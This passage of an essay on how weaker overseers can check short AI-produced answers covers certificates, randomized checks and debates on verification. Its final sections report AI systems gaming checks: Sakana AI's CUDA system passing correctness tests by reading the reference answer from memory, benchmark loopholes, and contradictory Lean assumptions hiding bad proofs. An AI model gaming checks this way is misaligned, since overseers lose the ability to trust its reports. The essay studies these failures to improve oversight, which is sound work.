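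A weaker overseer might do better with Aaronson's third sign, that the argument would also prove something stronger and perhaps false. The previous section's bad proof about 3 and n² shows this sign, because the same argument would prove a false claim about 4.

### Two short proofs that were right

Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality in 2014, after experts had tried for decades. Suppose a person's height and weight each have a 90% chance of falling within some range centred on the average. If the two were unrelated, both would fall in range 81% of the time. Under the inequality, correlation can never lower this figure below 81% for quantities that follow a joint bell curve, and the same kind of bound holds for any number of quantities.

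Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) describes Royen's proof. He defined a function that goes from the product of the separate chances to the joint chance as the amount of correlation increases, and showed that it always rises in between. The proof filled a few pages and used only classic techniques. Donald Richards, who had worked on the problem for 30 years, saw immediately that it was right. Most other experts either dismissed the proof or didn't hear about it. One of them, Bo'az Klartag, received three supposed proofs in a single email in 2015, found a mistake in one, and set aside the other two, including Royen's, for lack of time.

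Hao Huang's July 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture was received very differently. The conjecture is about functions that turn a string of yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that could each flip the output on their own, and the conjecture says this is closely tied to other measures of how complicated the function is. Researchers had known since 1992 that they could prove it by proving a simpler statement, that if you colour more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube red, some red corner must have many red neighbours.

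Huang proved that some red corner has at least √n red neighbours. On an ordinary cube, that means any five red corners include one with at least two red neighbours, although four red corners can be placed so that no two are neighbours. He started with the standard table of which corners are neighbours, changed the signs of some entries, and applied a 200-year-old theorem about such tables. The proof takes about a page and a half of a six-page paper.

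In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson says that about 99% of announcements that a conjecture like this has been resolved are either wrong or too complicated for outsiders to judge quickly. He was confident in this proof because he had read and understood it in about half an hour. The computer scientist Claire Mathieu told Quanta Magazine (*Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages*, 2019) that she had expected to understand nothing when she opened the paper, because a proof of a 30-year-old problem would probably be very long or very deep. But she and many others digested it in one sitting. *Tools and Sensitivity* (Lipton, 2019) notes that several bloggers had covered the proof by the following week.

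| | Royen | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A few pages | Six pages, with a proof of about one and a half |
| Author | Little-known retired statistician | Mathematician at Emory University |
| Presentation | Typed in Microsoft Word, then published in an obscure journal that listed Royen as an editor | Preprint on Huang's homepage |
| Route | Formulas that other experts on the problem did not have to hand | A reduction that experts had known since 1992 |
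| First readers | One expert accepted it at once, but most set it aside | Several prominent researchers read it within days |

Length can't explain the difference, because both proofs were short. The author and the presentation probably explain much of it, though neither is evidence about the mathematics. Royen used Word, and the first of Aaronson's ten signs is that a paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. Earlier false proofs of the inequality had also made experts wary.

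The route matters for a more legitimate reason, because it affects how easily readers can check the proof. Huang's readers already knew which statement would be enough and only had to check that he had proved it. Royen's proof was short but not very legible to most of the people who received it. He had proved something more general than the inequality, and his paper was hard to follow without the right background, according to Lipton (2017), in *A Great Solution*. News of the proof began to spread after two Polish mathematicians reorganised it in December 2015.

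Richards and Aaronson both accepted a correct short proof soon after reading it. This supports treating shortness as a reason to check an answer rather than reject it, since a proof like Huang's takes a competent reader half an hour to check. But two famous successes are weak evidence of how often short proofs are right, because magazines rarely cover the wrong ones.

### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

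Much of the suspicion about short answers comes from the belief that experts would have found an easy solution if one existed. This assumes that their failed attempts covered most of the easy routes. A mathematician quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Former IAS Scholar Resolves Sensitivity Conjecture in Simple Concise Proof* thought that people had missed Huang's proof partly because the problem has so many formulations, each suggesting a different approach. Lipton suggests something similar about Royen's proof.

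Experts can also all begin with the same wrong approach. Erdős problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score, and guessed that the highest possible score approaches one as the numbers in the set get larger. In April 2026, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, had obtained a proof from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas. Twenty failures that begin with the same move are much weaker evidence that a problem has no short solution than twenty independent failures would be.

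The model's proof was poorly written, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Tao and the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman later shortened it. The length of an answer therefore depends partly on who has edited it, and an overseer could see the same idea in a long or short version.

A long answer is no safer than a short one. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom says people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked, and that no human has read or will read.

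### Are short AI proofs more often wrong?

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides some direct evidence. One test gave language models 200 problems in a bare logical system with three kinds of axiom and one rule of inference, and a program checked every proof. For most models, the correct proofs tended to be shorter than the model's proofs overall. The exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, DeepSeek Reasoner and o3, whose correct proofs were longer on average. The longest proof, 2,045 lines from Gemini 2.5, was wrong.

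This apparent advantage of short proofs comes from mixing easy problems with hard ones. Easy problems tend to have short proofs, and models solve more of them. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that the correct proofs of two specialised models, Goedel Prover and DeepSeek Prover, averaged under three lines, but neither model proved any statement whose reference proof was longer than ten lines. Their short proofs were correct because the problems were easy, and a three-line answer from either model to a hard problem would have deserved no extra trust for being short.

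An overseer needs to know whether a short proof is more likely to be wrong than a long proof of the same problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also made a comparison that comes closer to answering this question, using only problems that at least three models had solved and at least three had got wrong. They divided the length of each proof by that of the shortest correct proof that any model had found. By this measure the pattern reversed, and wrong proofs were shorter on average than correct ones for 13 of the 16 models. For 11 models, wrong proofs were on average shorter than even the shortest correct proof.

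The models differed widely. GPT-5.1's wrong proofs were less than half as long as its right ones by this measure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were nearly three times as long. For several other models, the lengths were almost equal. Some models apparently stop too early when they can't solve a problem, and others keep writing. The problems are small logic exercises and the models are no longer the strongest, so the figures shouldn't be applied to research mathematics. They give some support for being suspicious of short answers, if the overseer is comparing answers to the same problem.

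### How much should shortness count?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of a solver's sound solutions are short, compared with 30% of its unsound ones. "Sound" here means that the solution solves the problem that was meant. Out of 100 solutions, the effect of learning that one is short depends on how many were sound to begin with:

| Sound solutions out of 100 | Short and sound | Short and unsound | Chance that a short solution is sound |
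|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 27 | About 4% |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 90 | 9 | 3 | 75% |

By Bayes' rule, a short answer divides the odds that a solution is sound by three, whatever they were before, because shortness is three times as common among unsound solutions. This lowers a 50% probability of soundness to 25%, but a 90% probability only to 75%. An overseer who rejected every short answer from the solver in the bottom row would turn down nine sound solutions to avoid three unsound ones. A longer answer is also only weak evidence that a solution is sound. In the middle row, 45 of the 80 longer solutions are sound, so seeing one raises the probability from 50% to only about 56%.

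One quick check can outweigh all of this. Suppose the overseer tries a small case that all sound solutions pass, but only one in five unsound ones do. In the middle row, all five sound short solutions pass and so do three of the 15 unsound ones, so a short solution that passes has about a 63% chance of being sound. In the bottom row, that chance rises to about 94%.

A stronger solver may change both assumed rates. It may find more short solutions that people have missed, which would raise the 10%. It may make fewer crude mistakes, which would lower the 30%, or become better at finding loopholes, which would raise it. If the two rates were equal, shortness would not be evidence either way. If 30% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones were short, learning that an answer was short would raise a 50% belief that it was sound to 75%.

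How suspicious a short answer is also depends on how the problem was chosen. According to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its AI agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Someone who runs a solver on hundreds of problems, many of them neglected, should expect its successes to include a lot of short, overlooked solutions like the one to problem 124. A short answer to a single famous problem that many experts have attacked from different directions deserves more suspicion, even from the same solver.

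A weaker overseer doesn't know either rate. To estimate them, the overseer needs a set of the solver's answers to similar problems, sorted into sound and unsound, but can't reliably do the sorting. Past verdicts are a poor substitute, because an overseer who has been rejecting short answers on sight will have recorded nearly all of them as unsound. The overseer could use easier problems with known answers, but easy problems have short solutions more often. Using another solver's rates is also risky. An overseer who had learned to distrust short logic proofs from GPT-5.1 would have had the wrong warning sign for Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs.

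## When can an overseer check a short answer without understanding how it was found?

An overseer doesn't need to know how often a solver's short answers are right if the answer comes with a *certificate*, an object that makes it easy to check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 isn't prime. The overseer can check the claim by multiplying them, whether the solver found them by a clever method or a lucky guess.

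"Does 8,051 have factors?" belongs to a class of questions called NP. A yes/no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this half-filled sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid is a certificate. Checking the grid takes one pass through the rows, columns and boxes, while finding it may mean trying a huge number of combinations. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists have long believed that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it.

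The definition covers only "yes" answers. If the sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid, and the overseer may have nothing short to check.

### A counterexample that fits in one post

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, whose general version dates from 1939, was false. He had found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the counterexample fit in a single post and that Alpöge had not yet published the prompts or the model's output. Other mathematicians could check the counterexample without them.

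The conjecture is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three numbers, each given by a polynomial in x, y and z. At any point, the rates at which each output changes with each input form a table of nine numbers. The Jacobian determinant is a number calculated from that table, and its size is the factor by which the map scales volumes near the point. If it isn't zero, different inputs close enough to that point have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original. A map with such a determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture, because no map could recover both inputs from that one output.

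Alpöge's map returns these three numbers:

- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that it merges the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2).

| | x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4 | x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2 |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | −3/2 |
| 1 + xy | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3xy | 4 | −1/2 |
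| First output | 1 × (−1/4) + 0 = −1/4 | (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| Second output | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| Third output | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Both points map to (−1/4, 0, 0). *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that also maps there.

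The overseer also has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some calculus. When x and y are both 0, the nine rates are 0, 0, 1 for the first output; 3z, 1, 0 for the second; and 2, 0, 0 for the third, so the determinant is −2 whatever z is. For the general case, the overseer writes out all nine rates as polynomials, applies the determinant formula, and collects terms, and everything cancels except −2. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, a blog post from that week, calls this a tedious but simple exercise, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a few lines of Mathematica.

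People who don't trust their own algebra or Mathematica can use a proof checker. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that the determinant is always −2 and that the three points have the same output. Others published checks in Lean on the day that Ramos et al. give as the date of the announcement.

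An overseer can easily check that the determinant is −2 at every point, even though there are infinitely many points and no amount of substituting would prove it. This is because two polynomials agree everywhere exactly when their coefficients match, and there are only finitely many coefficients to compare.

### The check came before the explanation

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Terence Tao says that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that the formula on its own looks like a "massive miracle". He notes that the determinant for a map of this degree could have had more than a thousand terms, and all of them except the constant had to vanish.

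*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that the mathematician David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July, four days after the announcement. In Tao's version, the map amounts to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The shared output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factorises as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). You can choose any of the three factors as the linear expression and multiply the other two to get the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same cubic. Nearby inputs still give different outputs, because a small change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly and you can still tell which one was the linear expression.

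Even then, Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the inputs to this multiplication can be relabelled as ordinary triples x, y, z, so he used a calculation instead. In September, van den Essen (2026), who had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, gave a more elementary route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. So two months after anybody with a computer could confirm the answer, a leading expert was still working out how someone might have found it.

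Asking a model for its opinion would have worked much worse than substituting. When the blogger asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found, Claude replied that no counterexample existed. An overseer who relied on that reply would have wrongly rejected the counterexample.

### Why proofs of the same conjecture were harder to judge

Many people had claimed to prove the conjecture, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner. Each proof contained a subtle error, according to Monash Lens. Readers had to follow the argument to find the error, and a reader who didn't find one could not be sure that there was none.

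The counterexample's brevity made it easier to verify, as Monash Lens says, but the kind of claim seems to matter much more. A proof of the conjecture has to cover every polynomial map with a constant non-zero determinant, and one bad step can ruin it, even if it is half a page long. A counterexample involves only one map, so if Alpöge's polynomials had filled ten pages, the overseer would have needed a computer for the substitution but no more insight. Gao gives five more counterexamples in three, four and five dimensions, with up to 12 inputs sharing a typical output, and verifies all the identities in exact arithmetic.

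An overseer can also use the counterexample to reject proofs quickly. Any argument that the conjecture holds in three or more dimensions must be wrong, and applying it to Alpöge's map should reveal which step fails. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. If an AI system produced a half-page proof of that case, a weaker overseer would be no better placed to judge it than Segre's readers were. A two-variable counterexample, however, would again take minutes to check.

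### A proof that looked right

The proof of Erdős problem 1196 that Liam Price obtained from GPT-5.4 Pro was of the harder kind. The problem is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n, where log is the natural logarithm. The claim is that if every number in the set is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier bound, due to Jared Duker Lichtman, was about 1.399.

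Price, an amateur, told Scientific American that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". He couldn't have confirmed it by trying examples. The whole numbers from 1,001 to 2,000 form a primitive set with a score of about 0.1, which is below 1, but you can't infer other sets' scores from it. Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised that it was special and alerted experts.

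*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that starts with a whole number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen factor. From 12, for example, the process divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with probability 28% and by 3 with probability 44%. Each number in the resulting chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of hitting each of the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. If you can make the chain hit each large number n with a probability of about 1/(n log n), those chances add up to roughly the set's score, so the score can't be much more than 1.

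Most of this is easy to follow, but the last step depends on the words "if you can arrange", and justifying them takes careful estimates about prime numbers. If the chance of hitting n were 30% lower, the same argument would only give a bound of about 1.43, which is worse than Lichtman's existing bound. A reader who followed the reasoning about chains but couldn't check the estimates would be unable to detect such an error, and could come away feeling that they had checked the proof.

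Accounts of the model's write-up differ. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) says the model's route led to a correct proof in less than a page, and quotes Lichtman calling it a "Book Proof", one so elegant that God would have written it down. But Lichtman also told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor". In the original discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao complained that AI proofs like this one dwell on routine parts and don't stress the most original ones.

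The same discussion gives the lengths of ten further attempts, which the research group Arb Research obtained by running the model again without internet search. Eight contained proofs of about 4,100 to 5,900 characters each, or roughly one to two printed pages. The two attempts without a proof were the longest, at about 6,800 and 8,800 characters. Most likely, the central idea fits on less than a page and the model's write-ups were longer and badly organised, so Lichtman could reasonably admire the argument and criticise the output. Either way, Price could not have judged the argument from its length.

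The experts did not need to know how the model had found the proof. The model's published reasoning summary does not include the formula for choosing the factors, and a mathematician in the discussion said the summary did nothing to explain where the idea came from. But the experts did have to understand the proof itself, which was not necessary for checking Alpöge's map. Alexeev and colleagues used the model's work as a starting point, and wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves.

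They also report that the company Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to translate a version of the proof into Lean. A Lean proof is a certificate for a claim about all cases, because a program can check every step, but producing one may take a lot of skilled work. With a Lean proof, an overseer who can't follow the estimates only has to check that the Lean statement matches what Erdős meant, though they could still get this wrong.

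### Checking with coin tosses

Sometimes an overseer can check an answer with little computation even though it comes with no certificate. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to do this for the product of two square matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a solver instead returns C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

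Freivalds' method lets the overseer check whether C is the product of A and B without redoing the whole multiplication. The overseer tosses a coin for each column, writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and multiplies by this list. Suppose both coins land heads, giving (1, 1). Multiplying B by the list gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8), or (11, 15). Multiplying A by that gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60), or (41, 93). If C were the right product, multiplying it by (1, 1) would give the same pair, but it gives (41, 94), so the overseer rejects C.

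| Coins | A × (B × coins) | C × coins | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

A right answer always passes, and a wrong one passes each round with a probability of at most one half, however large the tables are. This is because, if an entry in C is wrong, switching the coin for its column from 0 to 1 while the other coins stay fixed changes the mismatch in the entry's row, so the mismatch can't be zero both times. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

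Multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. A round of Freivalds' check takes about three million steps, so 20 rounds take about 60 million. The overseer has to toss the coins after the solver commits to an answer. If the solver knows the results of the tosses in advance, it can write a wrong table that passes, just as the program that always returns 5050 passes a test at n = 100.

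A similar trick works for Alpöge's determinant. If the determinant weren't always −2, its difference from −2 would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 14. By a standard result, such a polynomial is zero at a randomly chosen point with a probability of at most 14 divided by the number of values available for each coordinate. So if an overseer picks x, y and z at random from the whole numbers up to 14 million, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test. Random testing works this well because a nonzero polynomial of low degree is zero at only a small fraction of these points. It is less reliable for programs, which can be wrong on a single input out of billions that random tests would almost certainly miss.

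### Claims with no short certificate

Many claims have a short certificate when they are true but, as far as anyone knows, no general one when they are false.

| Claim | Certificate | Opposite claim |
|---|---|---|
| This program crashes on some input | The input | It never crashes |
| Some two-variable map breaks the Jacobian conjecture | The map and two points that it merges | No such map exists |
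| Eleven small hexagons fit inside a large one of this size | The arrangement | No smaller one would do |
| This plan contains a hidden message | The message and how to read it | It contains none |

The claims on the right are about all cases, for example that no flaw exists or that a design is the best possible. An overseer can look for exceptions, but failing to find one proves little. Mathematicians have proved the two-variable Jacobian conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100, but a counterexample could still exist at a higher degree.

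Some claims of this kind do have short certificates, though the overseer can't count on one being available. The claim that a number is prime rules out every possible factor, but in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. A solver may also be able to prove that a particular program never crashes, especially if the solver wrote the program with that in mind.

An overseer can check only some mathematics the way mathematicians checked Alpöge's map. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) says that the vast majority of open problems call for a general proof, not an object that a program can check. Even where an object would settle the problem, it may not exist. The maintainers of an earlier set of 50 such problems estimate that 10–40% have no solution of the required form.

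Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose 68 open Erdős problems and asked models either to prove or to disprove each one in Lean. This makes a much wider range of mathematics checkable, but a model can find a correct argument and still be marked wrong because it fails to write the argument in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument uses. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the four other systems solved none. The low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems, which Bloom picked for being hard and interesting, but some of the failures could come from translating arguments into Lean.

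### Is checking usually easier than finding?

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a developer who can easily score answers can let a model try repeatedly and learn from each score. Wei thinks this works best when people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and answers can be ranked instead of just passed or failed.

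Wei notes that checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and with good tests a reviewer doesn't have to read code line by line.

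The record since then fits his prediction quite well, including the Jacobian counterexample, but his main evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. But he also acknowledges that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare with. An easy check can also miss important problems. He says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson can only confirm things like whether photos load, not whether the site is free of security holes.

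In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. He says people who find checking easier are often thinking of problems in NP, but NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the observation is nearly circular. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

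One commenter replied that an overseer who asks for a program that halts, and gets one they can't make sense of, can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another commenter added that checking, in the sense used for NP, means checking a proof that the solver supplies. On this view, Wentworth's solver hasn't finished the job until it supplies that proof. For example, anyone can make a large semiprime (a number with exactly two prime factors) by multiplying two primes. An overseer who receives only the product would have to factorise it to be sure it is a semiprime, but the solver already has the two primes and could hand them over.

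This is a good reply when the solver can supply a proof, and it gives a weaker overseer a sensible rule, which is to hold the solver responsible for making the answer checkable. A commenter made the more formal point that checking can't be fundamentally harder than solving, since a checker can always solve the problem again and compare answers. This version is less helpful because a weaker overseer, by definition, can't reliably solve the problem again.

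Wentworth answered that a solver might be looking for something that merely seems fine, so asking it to try again could produce a more convincing mistake. He thinks the problem arises mainly with claims about all inputs. For example, secure software is easier to write than to verify. The first commenter agreed about the software but said that a particular flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He would struggle to find every bug in a large codebase, but if a second model flagged a possible bug, he could more easily tell whether it was real. Debate between models extends this idea.

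A third commenter objected that an overseer can fix every flaw a model reports and still not know that none are left. The first commenter had argued that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching each problem. That is probably enough for ordinary software, where people can fix most mistakes later, but not for a system whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that are hard to verify, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The first commenter replied that people can look for flaws that take one hour to notice, then ten, then a hundred, in areas such as software where an attack can eventually settle the question. The commenter had also looked at entries to a competition for writing C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and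 found the tricks easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. Searching for progressively harder cases seems the better way to make progress, because the two sides can then debate how quickly the difficulty grows instead of arguing about flaws nobody can see.

In June 2024, Wentworth published a follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which uses shopping rather than mathematics as its example. He attributes to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, the view that checking solutions is generally easy, and offers his own household goods as evidence against it. He believes most of them have flaws he would have paid to avoid, had he known what to look for. No certificate could prove that a particular fridge is best for him, because he can't state precisely what he wants from one. One commenter objected that a buyer only needs a fridge worth more than it costs, not the best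 one. Another objected that "choose a fridge" isn't a problem in the mathematical sense.

Both objections are fair, but the second partly supports Wentworth. People can ask for a certificate only after they have written down what would count as a solution, and much of what they might want from AI, including research on making it safe, resembles the fridge more than the Jacobian conjecture. One commenter distinguished between answers that a reviewer knows they can't verify and answers that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The reviewer can send back the first kind. Price's proof could have been either, depending on the reader. Someone who knew they couldn't check the estimates about primes could have passed it on to an expert. A reader satisfied by the story about chains would have approved it, even if the estimates had contained a fatal mistake.

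## How can a short answer pass a check and still not solve the problem?

An overseer can carry out a check perfectly and still approve an answer that doesn't solve the problem. The written problem statement may differ from what people meant, the tests may miss the failures that matter, or the checking program may have a bug. Even a correct answer can come from a *shortcut*, a route that satisfies the check while skipping what the problem required. All of these have misled people since the start of 2025, and each needs a different probe.

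### Which problem did the proof solve?

Erdős problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The goal is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and the gap a + b − n is large. For example, n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5 give a gap of 2. This works because 7! × 5! is 604,800, and 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times that.

A much easier way to get a large gap is to set a equal to n. Both products are then n! × b!, so the division always works, and the gap is b, which can be as large as you like. This answer is correct and takes one line, but it can't be what Erdős wanted to know. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, notes that the unrestricted question has easy solutions of this kind, and that one way to exclude them is to require a and b to be smaller than n by some fixed proportion.

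The wording on Bloom's website was vague, and nobody was sure which version Erdős had intended. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the question. Members of the site's forum agreed on what the problem should be and decided that Barreto had only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the agreed version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof of that version too.

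Lean accepted both proofs because, as with problem 124, it could only check the statements it was given. People told the proofs apart by asking what the question meant. An overseer can do this more systematically by having someone who hasn't seen the answer restate the problem, in ordinary language or in Lean, and then comparing the two versions. This takes much less skill than solving the problem. The overseer can also look for the easiest way to satisfy the statement as written, such as setting a equal to n.

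The forum's restatement was not independent in this sense, because its members had already seen the first proof. They could have picked the reading that the proof settled, though they picked one that it didn't. Even independent restatement can fail, because two people with the same misunderstanding will restate the problem in the same wrong way. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant.

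A restatement should also cover the assumptions around the theorem. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean forum that an AI system can make a bad proof look believable with something as simple as inconsistent variables declared before the theorem. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof that relies on them can be very short and valid without establishing the intended result.

### A program that did no work

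In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Sakana AI reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times, and had sped up some operations by a factor of 50 or more.

Sakana AI soon had to revise these results. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting how the scoring code used memory. The system had also found loopholes in the tasks themselves. The company apologised and rewrote the paper.

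The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark that compares a program's output and speed with those of a reference program. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several ways models have exploited the benchmark. In the simplest, the model's program did nothing and still passed, because the evaluation code read its output from the same part of memory where the reference program had left the right answer.

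In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the flawed tasks. Some programs had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

Some of the flawed tasks had a right answer that never changed. In one kind of task, the program must compute the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. Their average is always 1/n, so a program that returns 1/n without reading its input is correct every time. Testing the program on fresh inputs can't reveal the problem, so someone has to notice that the task itself is flawed.

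Another task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on one diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, nearly all of the usual billion multiplications are by zero. A program can instead multiply each row of the second matrix by one number from the diagonal, which takes only a million multiplications. A program that did this ran 51 times faster than the reference, and Lange and colleagues present it as an example of cheating.

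That seems harsh, because the trick is sound and elegantly simple, and anyone who needed the product would want to use it. But the reference program was wasteful, so the 51-fold speed-up doesn't show that the system is very good at writing GPU programs.

### Testing without knowing the answer

KernelBench tested each program on only one configuration of inputs. The obvious remedy is to test on inputs the solver hasn't seen. Lange and colleagues' new benchmark varies both the inputs and the starting values. The Stanford lab added an option to draw random numbers from several distributions, because well-behaved inputs can fail to reveal numerical errors.

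An overseer who can't work out the right outputs can still check how they should relate to one another. For example, doubling every number in one of two matrices should double their product. The program that sums whole numbers correctly only when n is even returns 24 for n = 7 and 36 for n = 8, a difference of 12 when it should be 8. The overseer also needs at least one known value, because a program that added 7 to every correct sum would still get the differences right. The overseer can run the program without a reference answer in memory, so the program can't copy one.

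Physical limits can also expose a fake. According to the Stanford lab, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. If a program appears to finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds, something must therefore be wrong. Someone who could never write the program can do this division, but it won't catch a fake with a plausible speed.

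The best-scoring answers deserve the most scrutiny. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a later review of Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000 programs. For each of 59 problems, the reviewers started with the fastest program that had passed the tests. If it seemed to be gaming the task, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. This order makes sense because a program that skips the work will usually be faster than one that does it. A developer who generates thousands of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is therefore selecting for answers that exploit flaws in the tests as well as for good answers.

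Loopholes in such checks are common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that models could pass 323 of them (16%) through a loophole.

### Passing the tests and failing review

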